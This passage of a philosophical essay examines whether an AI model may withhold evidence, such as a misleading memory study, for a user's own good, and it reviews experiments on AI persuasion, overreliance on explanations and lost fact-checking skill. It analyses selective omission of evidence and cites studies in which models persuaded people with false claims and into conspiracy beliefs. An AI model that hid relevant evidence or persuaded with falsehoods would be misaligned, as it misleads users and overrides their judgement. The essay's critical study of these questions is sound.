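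- Burden of proof: those who want to interfere can make a case, from the available evidence, that it is highly likely that everyone does or will benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives.
- Alignment: the reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge also favour the interference, or at least don't count against it.

The alignment condition avoids the need to weigh different kinds of reasons against each other. We have no common scale for comparing, say, an improvement in someone's beliefs with a loss of their privacy. To apply the condition, we only need to know whether each reason counts for or against intervening.

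An assistant that omits the memory study will struggle to meet the condition that everyone benefits. Suppose nine users in ten would multiply the odds by ten, and the tenth would read the study correctly. Hiding it greatly improves average accuracy by moving the nine closer to the correct 33%, but it moves the tenth from 33% down to 20%. A defender could reply that the condition should apply to a general policy over many topics, since the person who reads this study well will misread others and so may gain overall. That is possible, but the developer would then have to show that everyone gains from the whole policy, which is much harder than showing that people misread one study.

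The developer also has to compare hiding the study with alternatives, such as explaining it and saying that the estimate already includes it. To justify hiding it, the developer would need evidence that people still misread studies after a decent explanation, which calls for experiments on how people use reasons from an AI.

Whether the alignment condition holds depends on the user's situation. If someone is idly curious about a supplement, few other reasons apply. If they are ill and choosing a treatment, they have a claim to decide based on what is known, which counts against hiding the study even if the study would mislead them. If they ask whether any research supports the treatment, the assistant can hide the study only by answering falsely or evasively. A user who finds the study later may reasonably wonder what else the assistant left out, even on questions it answered correctly.

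Croce thinks the burden of proof can be too strict in everyday cases. A parent who puts a book of joke history out of a child's reach has no statistics, but has good reasons to think that this child would believe the jokes. So Croce also accepts other robust reasons for thinking that interfering will leave the person better off than the alternatives would. This makes interference easier to defend, but mainly for those who know the person well.

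### What a better belief is worth

Suppose hiding the study would improve the user's beliefs. Bullock asks why that improvement is valuable enough to justify interfering with someone, and argues that both obvious answers have problems.

One justification for epistemic paternalism is that accurate beliefs make people's lives go better. On that view it is just ordinary paternalism, and it gives no reason to prefer the truth when a falsehood would do people more good. Bullock's examples include American officials who exaggerated the dangers of drugs, which might keep people away from them, and doctors who prescribe placebos, which depend on deceiving the patient. Telling patients about a drug's side effects can bring them on, and people who think a little too well of themselves may be less likely to become depressed. Someone who hides a real study for the user's welfare would have the same kind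 of reason to invent one that would do the user good. They could still refuse because lying is wrong, but not because it would leave the user believing something false.

The other answer is that accurate beliefs are valuable in themselves. Their value then has to outweigh what Bullock calls personal sovereignty, a person's claim to decide matters that mainly concern themselves. She imagines playing physics lectures to someone who is asleep, so that they unknowingly learn quantum mechanics, which doesn't interest them or affect their welfare. It seems clear that they could rightly complain, and if so, the gain in knowledge doesn't outweigh the interference.

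Personal sovereignty is also a problem for the alignment condition, because it always supplies a reason against interfering with a competent adult. Taken strictly, the condition would then rule out every such interference, which Bullock thinks goes too far. She describes Daphne, who may have a one-in-four chance of having a child with Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease. Daphne takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and decides she doesn't want the result. Her anxiety grows, although her doctor knows she isn't a carrier. Telling her would override her decision, but Bullock thinks the benefits most likely outweigh that harm. She concludes that we have to weigh the reasons after all, even though this is difficult. In *On the Viability of Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), by contrast, Ahlstrom-Vij maintains that practices of this kind don't violate personal autonomy.

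The sleeper is a hard case for Bullock's opponents because the sleeper never asked about physics. Our user did ask about the supplement and presumably wants the right answer, so an assistant that improves their estimate serves an aim they already have. This weakens the second horn of Bullock's dilemma, but it does little to justify withholding the relevant studies. Someone who wants the right answer will often want to know about those studies too, and the assistant could ask.

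Pritchard also thinks defenders of paternalism have to explain why knowledge matters. He points out that some activities have standards that give other people no reason to care. A good memory for trains makes someone a better trainspotter, but we wouldn't restrict anyone's freedom just to improve theirs. He thinks there is some case for valuing true belief for its own sake, and a much better case for valuing understanding. Like Hills, he holds that a person can know something because someone told them, without understanding it. Pritchard argues that understanding always takes either real skill or overcoming a real obstacle, and that achievements of this kind are part of a good life.

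Truth and understanding can conflict. Pritchard describes hiding something from a person because it would make them doubt truths, even though they need to notice it to understand their situation. The memory study fits this description fairly well. A user who never sees it keeps a tolerable estimate of 20%, but misses a chance to learn why small studies deserve little weight. A veritist can count the later mistakes this lesson would prevent, so veritism and Pritchard's view may agree about a user who reads health news every day. They disagree about someone who will never see another study. In that case Pritchard's view looks less convincing, since it's hard to believe that a good life depends on understanding one trial of a supplement.

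Pritchard defends some forms of paternalism, but he recommends different interferences from Goldman's. A parent who holds back an answer so that a child can work it out is being paternalistic for the sake of the child's understanding, and Pritchard thinks this can make people freer in the long run. But his account seems to fail on the first part of Bullock's dilemma. If understanding matters because it is part of a flourishing life, then promoting it is only one way to promote welfare, and a paternalist who values welfare will sometimes have to sacrifice understanding for it.

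Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, tries to escape the dilemma by changing the account of autonomy. Bullock's personal sovereignty is like a territory that others may not enter uninvited. Croce uses another idea from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, on which autonomy is a condition that people have in degrees. It includes rational choice, self-government, good judgement and self-reliance. On this account, an interference can intrude on someone's territory and still leave them more autonomous. Croce thinks this gain can outweigh the intrusion, even if the person ends up less happy.

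Croce's main example is Sarah, who grew up in a small community that believes the CIA was behind 9/11 and the Kennedy assassination. She moves to the city and asks her friend Mary never to discuss these theories. After learning about Sarah's background, Mary shows her evidence against them, along with articles about how closed groups sustain such beliefs. Croce accepts that Sarah may lose her peace of mind and that her relations with her family may suffer. He still thinks Mary was right, because Sarah can now choose for herself how to live, without her community controlling what she hears.

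Croce's answer may defend epistemic paternalism, but it doesn't justify hiding evidence. Mary gives Sarah reasons that the community had kept from her. An assistant that hides the memory study does something closer to what the community did, though with better intentions, and it leaves the user as likely as before to misread the next study. By Croce's standard, explaining the study is easier to justify than hiding it. In his one case of hiding, a recruiter removes the names from 200 CVs so that her colleague, who is biased against women, can shortlist the best applicants fairly. But a name has no bearing on whether someone can do the job, so the colleague loses nothing he needed, whereas the study does bear on whether the supplement works.

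Croce also admits a problem with the scope of his answer. Bullock's dilemma concerns competent adults and excludes people who can't make decisions about their own inquiry, such as young children. Croce says he has no ready answer to whether the biased recruiter, who doesn't know about his bias, is competent to decide how to read CVs. If the recruiter isn't, the same could be true of almost anyone, since nearly everyone has some bias they can't see. An assistant that treated every misreading as a sign of incompetence would have permission to manage all its users.

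### Effects on other questions

The calculation for the memory study covered one claim, but a study usually bears on several questions. Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that hiding evidence can therefore improve someone's belief about one thing while damaging their beliefs about others. He calls the damage an epistemic spillover, by analogy with a factory that satisfies its customers but also pollutes.

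Joshi illustrates this with characters from a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, and he wants Peacock to believe it too. He knows that she will hold Scarlett's bitter divorce from Green against Scarlett, so he doesn't tell her that someone saw Scarlett leaving the mansion that evening. Peacock concludes that Wadsworth did it. But she also knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. Green had been about to report Wadsworth for insurance fraud. If Peacock had heard about the sighting, she would have worked out that Scarlett was part of the fraud.

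The same thing could happen with the memory study. Suppose it also recorded dizziness among participants who took a common blood-pressure drug. The assistant leaves out the study to protect the user's estimate about memory, unaware that the user takes that drug and has felt dizzy for a week. To rule out such cases, the assistant would have to know how the study bears on other questions and what else this user knows.

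Spillovers could also be good, so a critic might ask why they should count against paternalism. Joshi replies that people are generally fairly good at seeing what evidence supports. They can tell from wet streets that it has rained, so on average they will be worse off without a piece of evidence. He adds that people who hide evidence share responsibility for harm that follows, and that pointing to some benefit doesn't cancel this responsibility. His first reply only partly answers a paternalist who says that people misread small medical studies in particular. Someone who overrates the study's finding about memory may also overrate its finding about dizziness, but would at least ask a doctor about the dizziness.

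Joshi allows exceptions where the person interfering knows the whole area and the effects stay inside it, as when a teacher explains long division to young children. He also treats courts as special, because a correct verdict in a criminal trial matters far more than a juror's other beliefs, and jurors can look up whatever they like afterwards. But public questions such as climate policy draw on many fields, so a specialist who hides evidence either ignores its effects in other fields or makes judgements about fields they don't know. Joshi's cautionary example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who made unsupported claims that large doses of vitamin C could cure diseases including cancer.

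A general-purpose assistant may be less exposed to this problem than Pauling, because it has some knowledge of most fields. But it does no better than Mustard on the other requirement, knowing what else the person knows. Joshi mentions a gentler method, taken from the philosopher Endre Begby, in which the expert tells people that the misleading evidence exists and that the research has already taken it into account. This is the short reply the assistant could give about the memory study, and it leaves the user free to notice the dizziness.

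### People who go unheard

Hiding evidence can also affect the people who produced it. Suppose the weak evidence is a survey by a patients' organisation, reporting side effects that doctors had dismissed. The sample is small, the respondents were self-selected, and an assistant could correctly predict that readers will make too much of the results. If the assistant leaves the survey out of all its answers, it takes away one of the few ways these patients had to be heard.

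The usual word for this is *silencing*, and *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* connects the two debates. It points out that paternalistic practices remove people's agency because nobody consults them first, as when others settle a school curriculum without asking the students. In the survey example nobody consults the readers or the patients, and the omission isn't even meant to improve the patients' beliefs. An assistant could also silence readers if it predicted from their age or schooling that they would misread a study and therefore didn't show it to them.

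Defenders of paternalism have two replies. First, Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition can take account of the patients, since unfairness to them is a reason against the omission that has nothing to do with the reader's knowledge. Second, some interference protects people who would otherwise get an unfair hearing. The recruiter who removes names from CVs protects the women who applied, and Croce remarks that the recruiter might be entitled to do this for their sake even if not for her colleague's. Both replies are sound, but they support hiding things that would bias a reader against a speaker, not hiding what the speaker said.

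### Who may interfere

Goldman held that we may accept a particular case of epistemic paternalism only if we have grounds for thinking the person in control is an expert. By an expert he meant, roughly, someone who has or can find true answers to the main questions in a field. Croce argues that such expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Expertise isn't sufficient to justify interference because an expert may not notice what someone needs. Croce imagines a young mathematician, Joseph, who is working on Hilbert's third problem. He knows that it has a solution but wants to work it out himself so that he understands it fully. His supervisor, a leading mathematician, stops at his desk and tells him the answer before he can say a word. She means to help, but she spoils what he was trying to do. The unwelcome interference here is giving a bare verdict, so the arguments about hiding reasons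 can also apply to an assistant that gives its conclusions too quickly.

Expertise isn't necessary either. The recruiter who removed the names knew no more about recruitment than her colleague did, but she knew about his bias. In a variant of the case, she also knows that he distrusts his co-workers and will trust her less if she removes the names. Croce thinks she would then be wrong to remove them.

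Croce's own requirements concern the person interfering more than the subject. The interferer must be better placed than the other person on the matter, even if only because they lack a particular bias. Their judgement must come from their own competence and not from luck, which rules out someone whose view is right because a laboratory swapped two identical test results. They must also be good at helping people who know less, which includes sensing what the person needs and can make use of, and having the practical wisdom to see when it would be better to leave them alone.

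An assistant may meet Goldman's standard on some subjects, since the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested nearly always answered factual questions correctly at first. But deciding to hide a study of supplements requires knowing how a reader will weigh it, and an assistant can know the facts about supplements without knowing that.

Croce's standard is harder to meet, because an assistant often has little more than a few lines of text from a stranger. People are poor at guessing what strangers believe. Joshi cites research in which supporters of one American party thought the other side's views were more extreme than they were, and those most involved in persuading others were more likely to make this mistake. An assistant won't necessarily make the same mistakes, but its developer would have to show that it doesn't.

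But not knowing people individually can't be enough to rule out interference. The drafters of the Federal Rules of Evidence didn't know the jurors, and Croce thinks an institution such as a health department can have the relevant abilities if the people who design its procedures have them and the procedures reflect this. He also thinks that the more people an interference affects, the harder it is to weigh the reasons for and against it. He has hundreds or thousands of people in mind, but an assistant may serve millions. Larger schemes have been proposed. Aird (2022), in *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism*, reports that epistemic paternalism was one of the suggested responses to false beliefs about Covid-19.

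Unlike a parent or supervisor, a developer can study how thousands of people read the same kind of evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof requires statistical evidence of this sort. But good evidence about most users would still not apply to the one in ten who reads the study correctly or the one who takes the blood-pressure drug.

An assistant can also correct a user who misjudges the evidence. A judge can't follow jurors into the jury room and correct them when they give too much weight to an old conviction, so the judge must either let them hear about it or keep it from them. An assistant can show the user the study, ask what they now think the chance is, and, if they say 71%, explain why that is too high.

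## Do people judge better when an AI gives reasons?

Both sides of this dispute make claims about what people do with reasons. Those who would hide the memory study expect users to misread it, while those who object to a bare "about 9%" expect users to benefit from seeing the count of 1,000 people. Users might form a more accurate belief now, become more likely to notice when the assistant is wrong, or learn to work out the next test result alone. They can get one of these benefits without the others. A user who accepts everything a reliable assistant says will be right most of the time, but will miss every mistake it makes and may learn nothing.

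### Accuracy now

Few people seem less open to evidence than those who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought such beliefs served needs other than accuracy, such as showing loyalty to a group, and that no short conversation could shift them for long. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two experiments that suggested otherwise. Believers described a theory and their evidence for it, then discussed it with a language model that had instructions to argue against it. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large.)

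It wasn't clear that the reasons had caused the change. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and may have deferred to a source they took to be neutral. They may also have liked its politeness, or given up when faced with long answers. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults named a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4 and then rated their confidence again. The researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. For other groups, they cut the model's replies to about half the usual length or instructed it to inform people rather than persuade them. The effect persisted through each of these changes, and shrank substantially only when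 the model had to persuade people without evidence or argument, although it still told them the theory was false.

In the second experiment, which had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2, a single message that addressed the participant's own evidence worked about as well as a conversation, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on dialogue either.

The group that heard no evidence got rhetoric instead, which is close to a bare verdict. If people simply deferred to the machine, that should have worked nearly as well as the full conversation, but it didn't. This is good evidence that people respond to the content of reasons, but weaker evidence that none of the other features matters. The researchers planned for groups large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of a quarter. A model told to argue without evidence also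 makes for an odd conversation, and it may do worse than an assistant that gives a plain short answer.

These results count against hiding evidence on the grounds that people can't use it. The participants held beliefs that they had good reason to give up, and a few relevant facts moved them in the right direction. But they had agreed to a paid study, and the model presented counterevidence without being asked. An ordinary user has to bring up the theory, and may leave when the assistant disagrees. The AI also argued for the truth in nearly every conversation, because the researchers had set out to correct false beliefs, so it remains an open question how people respond to bad reasons.

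Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion on questions with no right answer. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged text messages about it with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The AI models were instructed to persuade by providing information, so their method looked a lot like reason-giving.

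In the first two experiments combined, the AI moved people 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved theirs 8.3 points, even though they had helped to choose the issues, had researched them in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, but chance could explain the increase.

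The AI's advantage over the debaters was mostly volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This fits Costello and colleagues' suggestion that people could correct conspiracy beliefs as well as an AI does if they had the same facts available.

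The two teams disagree about whether claims have to be true to persuade. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. That difference is weak evidence, because there are so few groups and the two counts must rise and fall together. More troublingly, participants' ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite later work, led by Costello, in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

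So people respond to reasons, but they often respond to false ones in the same way. Defenders of paternalism can fairly cite this, since it resembles the misreading of the memory study that they fear. But it also counts against letting an assistant manage what people hear, because they would have trouble noticing if it got the facts wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary assistants have this effect. They aren't usually instructed to change someone's mind about immigration or taxes, and their users want answers for some purpose, whereas these participants lost nothing by accepting a falsehood. The effect also mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations the researchers could follow up, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. One conversation with an assistant probably has little lasting effect, but many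 people talk to one every day, so small effects could add up.

### Catching the AI's errors

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasons help people notice an AI's mistakes. In the study, 308 American adults each answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Sometimes Theta gave only the answer, and sometimes it added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table gives the percentage of participants who submitted Theta's answer as their own.

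| What Theta gave | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The right-hand column measures overreliance, which is high throughout because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. Explanations raised overreliance by 4.6 percentage points, but they also raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points, so they improve people's overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time. Someone who cares only about how many true beliefs people end up with should therefore prefer an explanation to a bare verdict from almost any assistant worth using.

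The explanations did this by making people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that combines several kinds of input. Explanations increased the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share who overruled wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that chance could explain. People benefited from the explanations because most of the advice they accepted was good, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

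This is a problem for anyone who defends reason-giving as a safeguard, but it gives little support to withholding reasons. More than three quarters of participants accepted the wrong answer when Theta gave no reason. Leaving out the explanation kept fewer than five people in a hundred from accepting a wrong answer, and it also kept 11 in a hundred from accepting a correct one. People who got sources and no explanation were the least likely to accept a wrong answer. On these figures, they would do better than people who got only an explanation unless the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Many current assistants are right more often than that on simple questions of fact, but fewer are on questions as hard as these.

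Explanations also affect whether people want to ask more questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants expected to ask a follow-up question. When it explained its wrong answer, only 27.6% did, and participants were more confident in their final answers. According to the respect argument, short answers are acceptable as long as users can ask for more. These figures suggest that people who get a short answer often want to ask more, while a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer seem settled. But participants couldn't put their questions to Theta, so we don't know whether a further reply would have corrected them or persuaded them further.

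Some explanations contained contradictions that users could check. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. A user could catch this with one division. Among wrong answers with explanations, people accepted 69.7% of those that contradicted themselves and 83.3% of the others. This is the benefit that defenders of reason-giving hope for, though people still accepted most of the self-contradictory answers. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and they concerned different questions from the rest, so some of the gap may come from the questions.

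Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources themselves may have helped less than this gap suggests. Research on effort offers an explanation for why the others didn't check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes it as showing that explanations keep people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting.

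Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window. They showed 208 people an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, along with a figure for its certainty and two documents that participants could open with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither. All three groups said the documents were most useful, whether the AI was right or wrong. People with an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Participants tended to rely on the explanations if they trusted the system more, and on the documents if they trusted it less.

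This suggests that an assistant's summary of the evidence can replace the evidence in a user's thinking. But the experiment probably overstates how closely people look at the evidence. In trial sessions, participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, instead of whether each claim was true. Someone who asks an assistant a passing question on a phone rarely has two relevant documents beside the answer and a researcher waiting for a decision.

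### Reasoning on display

Many assistants now show a version of the steps they wrote before reaching an answer, which engineers call a chain of thought. This might seem the fullest kind of reason-giving, since the user can follow the whole argument and look for errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people manage to do this. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, and set out its solutions in six formats. They planted one error in each of 42 solutions and asked 50 people to find the errors.

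Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. The formats they preferred also led them to report more errors in correct solutions and to trust solutions they had little wish to verify. So an interface that people rate as clear and helpful may leave them worse at noticing mistakes, and a company that chooses a format by asking users which they prefer could pick the wrong one. The participants knew they were looking for errors, while most users of an assistant are not looking for them. The planted errors were also simple, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, so real errors may be harder to spot.

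People may also check reasoning less carefully when they like the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants' trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning they saw was flawed. Those who agreed more noticed fewer of the flaws. Participants were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill them in without realising it. This makes selective reason-giving harder to guard against. An assistant that hides the rise from 1% to 9% leaves this kind of gap, and an anxious user hoping for reassurance has little reason to look for it.

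Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, conclude from problems like these that people should stop asking models for their reasons. Their paper, from November 2026, is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A displayed chain of thought looks like a person thinking, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence".
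2. This leads people to treat the system as something with a mind, to which they could hand over a judgement.
3. People also tend to believe that machines are more objective and more capable than they are, and this belief is what makes them actually hand it over.
4. But the displayed steps may not describe how the model reached its answer, so they don't justify that trust.

Lack and colleagues accept that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily make people defer more to an AI, but they cite evidence, mostly from medicine, that explanations in general can. In one set of experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, lay people who saw explanations became more likely to follow the AI's wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. In another study, some participants noticed that an explanation contradicted known medical facts and still deferred, reasoning that "the model must know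 something I don't". They treated the AI's verdict as preemptive, letting it replace a reason they already had.

The fourth step matters less for some reasons than for others. The count of 1,000 people supports "about 9%" however the assistant arrived at the figure, so a user who checks the count doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. Whether the steps are a faithful record matters when the user can't test the conclusion directly and takes the steps as a sign of good thinking. Lack and colleagues also say there is no evidence that explanations help people reject incorrect outputs, but Kim and colleagues' self-contradicting answers are some evidence that they can, if the explanation contains an error the reader can spot. The medical findings are a good reason to warn people that an explanation isn't proof, but they don't show that people would do better with the verdict alone.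 A lay person who accepts a wrong diagnosis with reasons may well accept it without them.

### Skill once the AI is gone

Even an assistant whose answers are always right might leave its users no better at judging for themselves. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested this for fact-checking. Althea is an AI system that finds and organises evidence about a claim, and its designers drew on Elgin's idea that a responsible judge is the source of their own conclusions. They recruited 961 American adults to judge whether claims about politics, health and international affairs were supported, refuted or short of evidence. Each person belonged to one of four groups:

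- Evidence without a verdict (203 people): participants chose how to investigate, for example by looking at the source, at earlier fact-checks or at the arguments on each side. Althea supplied what it found and invited them to update their judgement as they went.
- Verdict with evidence (218 people): participants read Althea's suggested verdict along with the sources and evidence for it.
- Searching alone (321 people): participants checked the claim with whatever websites or tools they would normally use.
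- Unrelated news (219 people): participants read news stories and had no checking to do.

Everyone judged claims straight after the task. About ten days later, the researchers invited them back to judge claims without Althea. The two AI groups and the news group judged five claims from the first session and five new ones, and the searchers judged only the new ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column.

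| Group | Straight after | Ten days later, same claims | Ten days later, new claims | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | 83.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| Verdict with evidence | 84.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 70.6 |
| Searching alone | 73.2 | not tested | 77.1 | 45.8 |
| Unrelated news | 59.1 | 49.3 | 61.4 | 67.3 |

Immediately after the task, both AI groups did about one standard deviation better than the people who had read unrelated news, and also better than those who had searched alone. Ten days later, the AI groups did no better than the news group on new claims, and they had forgotten most of what they had learned about the original ones. Only the searchers kept an advantage, and they also remained the most confident.

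Leaving out the verdict didn't protect people's skill either, even though this group had the kind of help that proponents of the agency argument recommend: evidence, a choice of questions and an invitation to decide for themselves. Churina and colleagues interviewed eight people separately from the experiment, and one user of Althea said, "I know why I believe this now, not just what the answer is." The experiment suggests that someone can feel this and still be no better at judging the next claim. But it is not a clean test of withholding verdicts. The paper says in one place that this group got no verdict and in another that they got one after reviewing the evidence, and one of Althea's options summarised what professional fact-checkers had concluded.

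The searchers' success is harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues added this group in a later phase, so people weren't randomly assigned to search or use the AI. Fewer than half of the searchers came back, and those who did may have been the most motivated. The group's lead over the news readers would disappear if the missing searchers would have averaged about 48% on the new claims. But no group scored that low, and the searchers stay ahead after the researchers' adjustment for dropouts, so the lead is probably not all due to who returned. The searchers also had the advantage of practising without an AI before a test without one. Some of them may have looked up the new claims at home, as the researchers had invited them to do the first time, which would be a useful habit but not unaided judgment.

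Churina and colleagues explain the result by the well-known finding that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what someone presents to them. This fits their figures, but searching doesn't always help. They cite earlier research in which people who searched online to evaluate false stories became more likely to believe them. Professional fact-checkers had already examined the claims in this experiment, so a search would often have turned up the right answer.

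An earlier and much smaller study seems to show that AI can make people worse at judging news on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 people, of whom 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, before judging new items alone. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had the AI's help. But their accuracy on the new items fell over the month, and by week four it was 15.3 points lower than at the start. Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

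Rani and colleagues also tested people at the start of each session, before the AI had said anything. That score was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero, a drop small enough to be chance. If the AI had eroded people's skill, the loss should have shown there as well. The steeper fall in scores after each conversation could mean that people had got used to having help or were tired. Boredom with the task may also have played a part, since the study had no group that judged the same kind of news for a month without AI. In Churina and colleagues' larger experiment, the AI groups ended up level with the news readers, so they had failed to improve rather than lost the ability they started with.

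The way the AI talked may matter. In Rani and colleagues' conversations, participants whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before getting help (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). This is weak support for the philosophical tutor that Koralus describes, because the researchers compared many conversational habits with people's scores after the fact, and participants who already reason well may draw different replies from the model. Churina and colleagues assigned people to a version that invited them to reason step by step, and found no lasting gain in accuracy.

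Neither experiment shows how people would use an assistant they can keep. Most users will still have one next month, so the decline in their unaided judgement harms them only when the assistant is wrong or unavailable. The AI in both studies was also nearly always right. Before they began, Rani and colleagues removed the six items it had misjudged, so they measured how well people could do without the AI but not whether they could correct its mistakes.

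More importantly for the understanding argument, neither study had a group that received only a verdict. Reasons from an AI didn't teach people in these studies to judge new claims, but we can't tell whether the reasons taught them more than a verdict would have. Researchers could compare the two using the test-result example. They could give one group "about 9%" and another the count of 1,000 people, then ask both a month later to work out a new result for a condition that affects 5% of people.

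## Can giving reasons be paternalistic, and does asking the user settle it?

The people whom Costello and colleagues' AI argued out of conspiracy theories had signed up for a study, but users of an assistant sometimes get an argument they didn't ask for. Suppose the user with the positive test already knows about false alarms, has booked an appointment, and asks the assistant only for help writing a list of questions for the doctor. The assistant first explains at length that most positive results are false alarms and that people tend to misjudge them. The user could check all of this and may still feel that the assistant has talked down to them.

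### Unwanted reasons

Philosophers have often treated rational persuasion, which means trying to change someone's mind by giving them reasons, as the respectful alternative to paternalism. George Tsai argued in 2014 that it can itself be paternalistic when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to notice the relevant reasons or weigh them properly. Offering the reasons can then insult the person by conveying that distrust, and can intrude on thinking they were entitled to do alone. The assistant's lecture fits this description fairly well. The assistant assumes the user has missed the main point, reveals that assumption by explaining the point, and interrupts them while they are deciding what to ask the doctor.

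It is unclear whether a language model can distrust anyone, but an unwanted explanation intrudes on the user either way, because the user has to read past it and can't forget it at will. In Croce's story, the supervisor spoils Joseph's work on Hilbert's third problem by telling him the answer. Telling him the key step of the proof, which is a reason, would have spoiled it just as thoroughly.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a comment on Tsai's article, accepts that giving reasons can be objectionable. It takes Tsai to think that unwanted reasons are wrong because they undermine the value of the person's life, and argues instead that they are wrong because they go against the person's will. The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same reply. On the second account, a user who enjoys lectures on probability has no complaint, even if the assistant's developer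 wrote the lecture out of a low opinion of its users. A user who has said "no caveats, please" does have a complaint, even if the caveat is tactful and comes from respect. So does Sarah, whose friend Mary showed her evidence that Sarah had asked her never to bring up, even if Croce is right that Sarah ended up more autonomous.

The will-based account gives less guidance when people have no settled wishes. Most users haven't decided whether they want an explanation of false alarms until they see one, so the assistant has to guess.

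Bondy (2024) defends rational persuasion in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, arguing that if it is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, and that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. A defender could say the same of the lecture, since someone who really wanted to reason with the user would have found out what the user already knew. This defends the ideal well, but an assistant's designer has to deal with replies that fall short of it. A reply can consist entirely of true and relevant reasons and still be disrespectful, whether or not we call it rational persuasion.

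### Choosing among true reasons

Someone can also use true reasons to steer another person. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about the development of the fetus that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks these facts are true but would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and says that A rationally manipulates B when five conditions hold:

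1. A aims to persuade B of some claim.
2. A believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. A knows of a true piece of evidence that B might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. A deliberately doesn't mention it, out of concern that it would mislead B.
5. B has no compelling reason to expect A to leave out such things.

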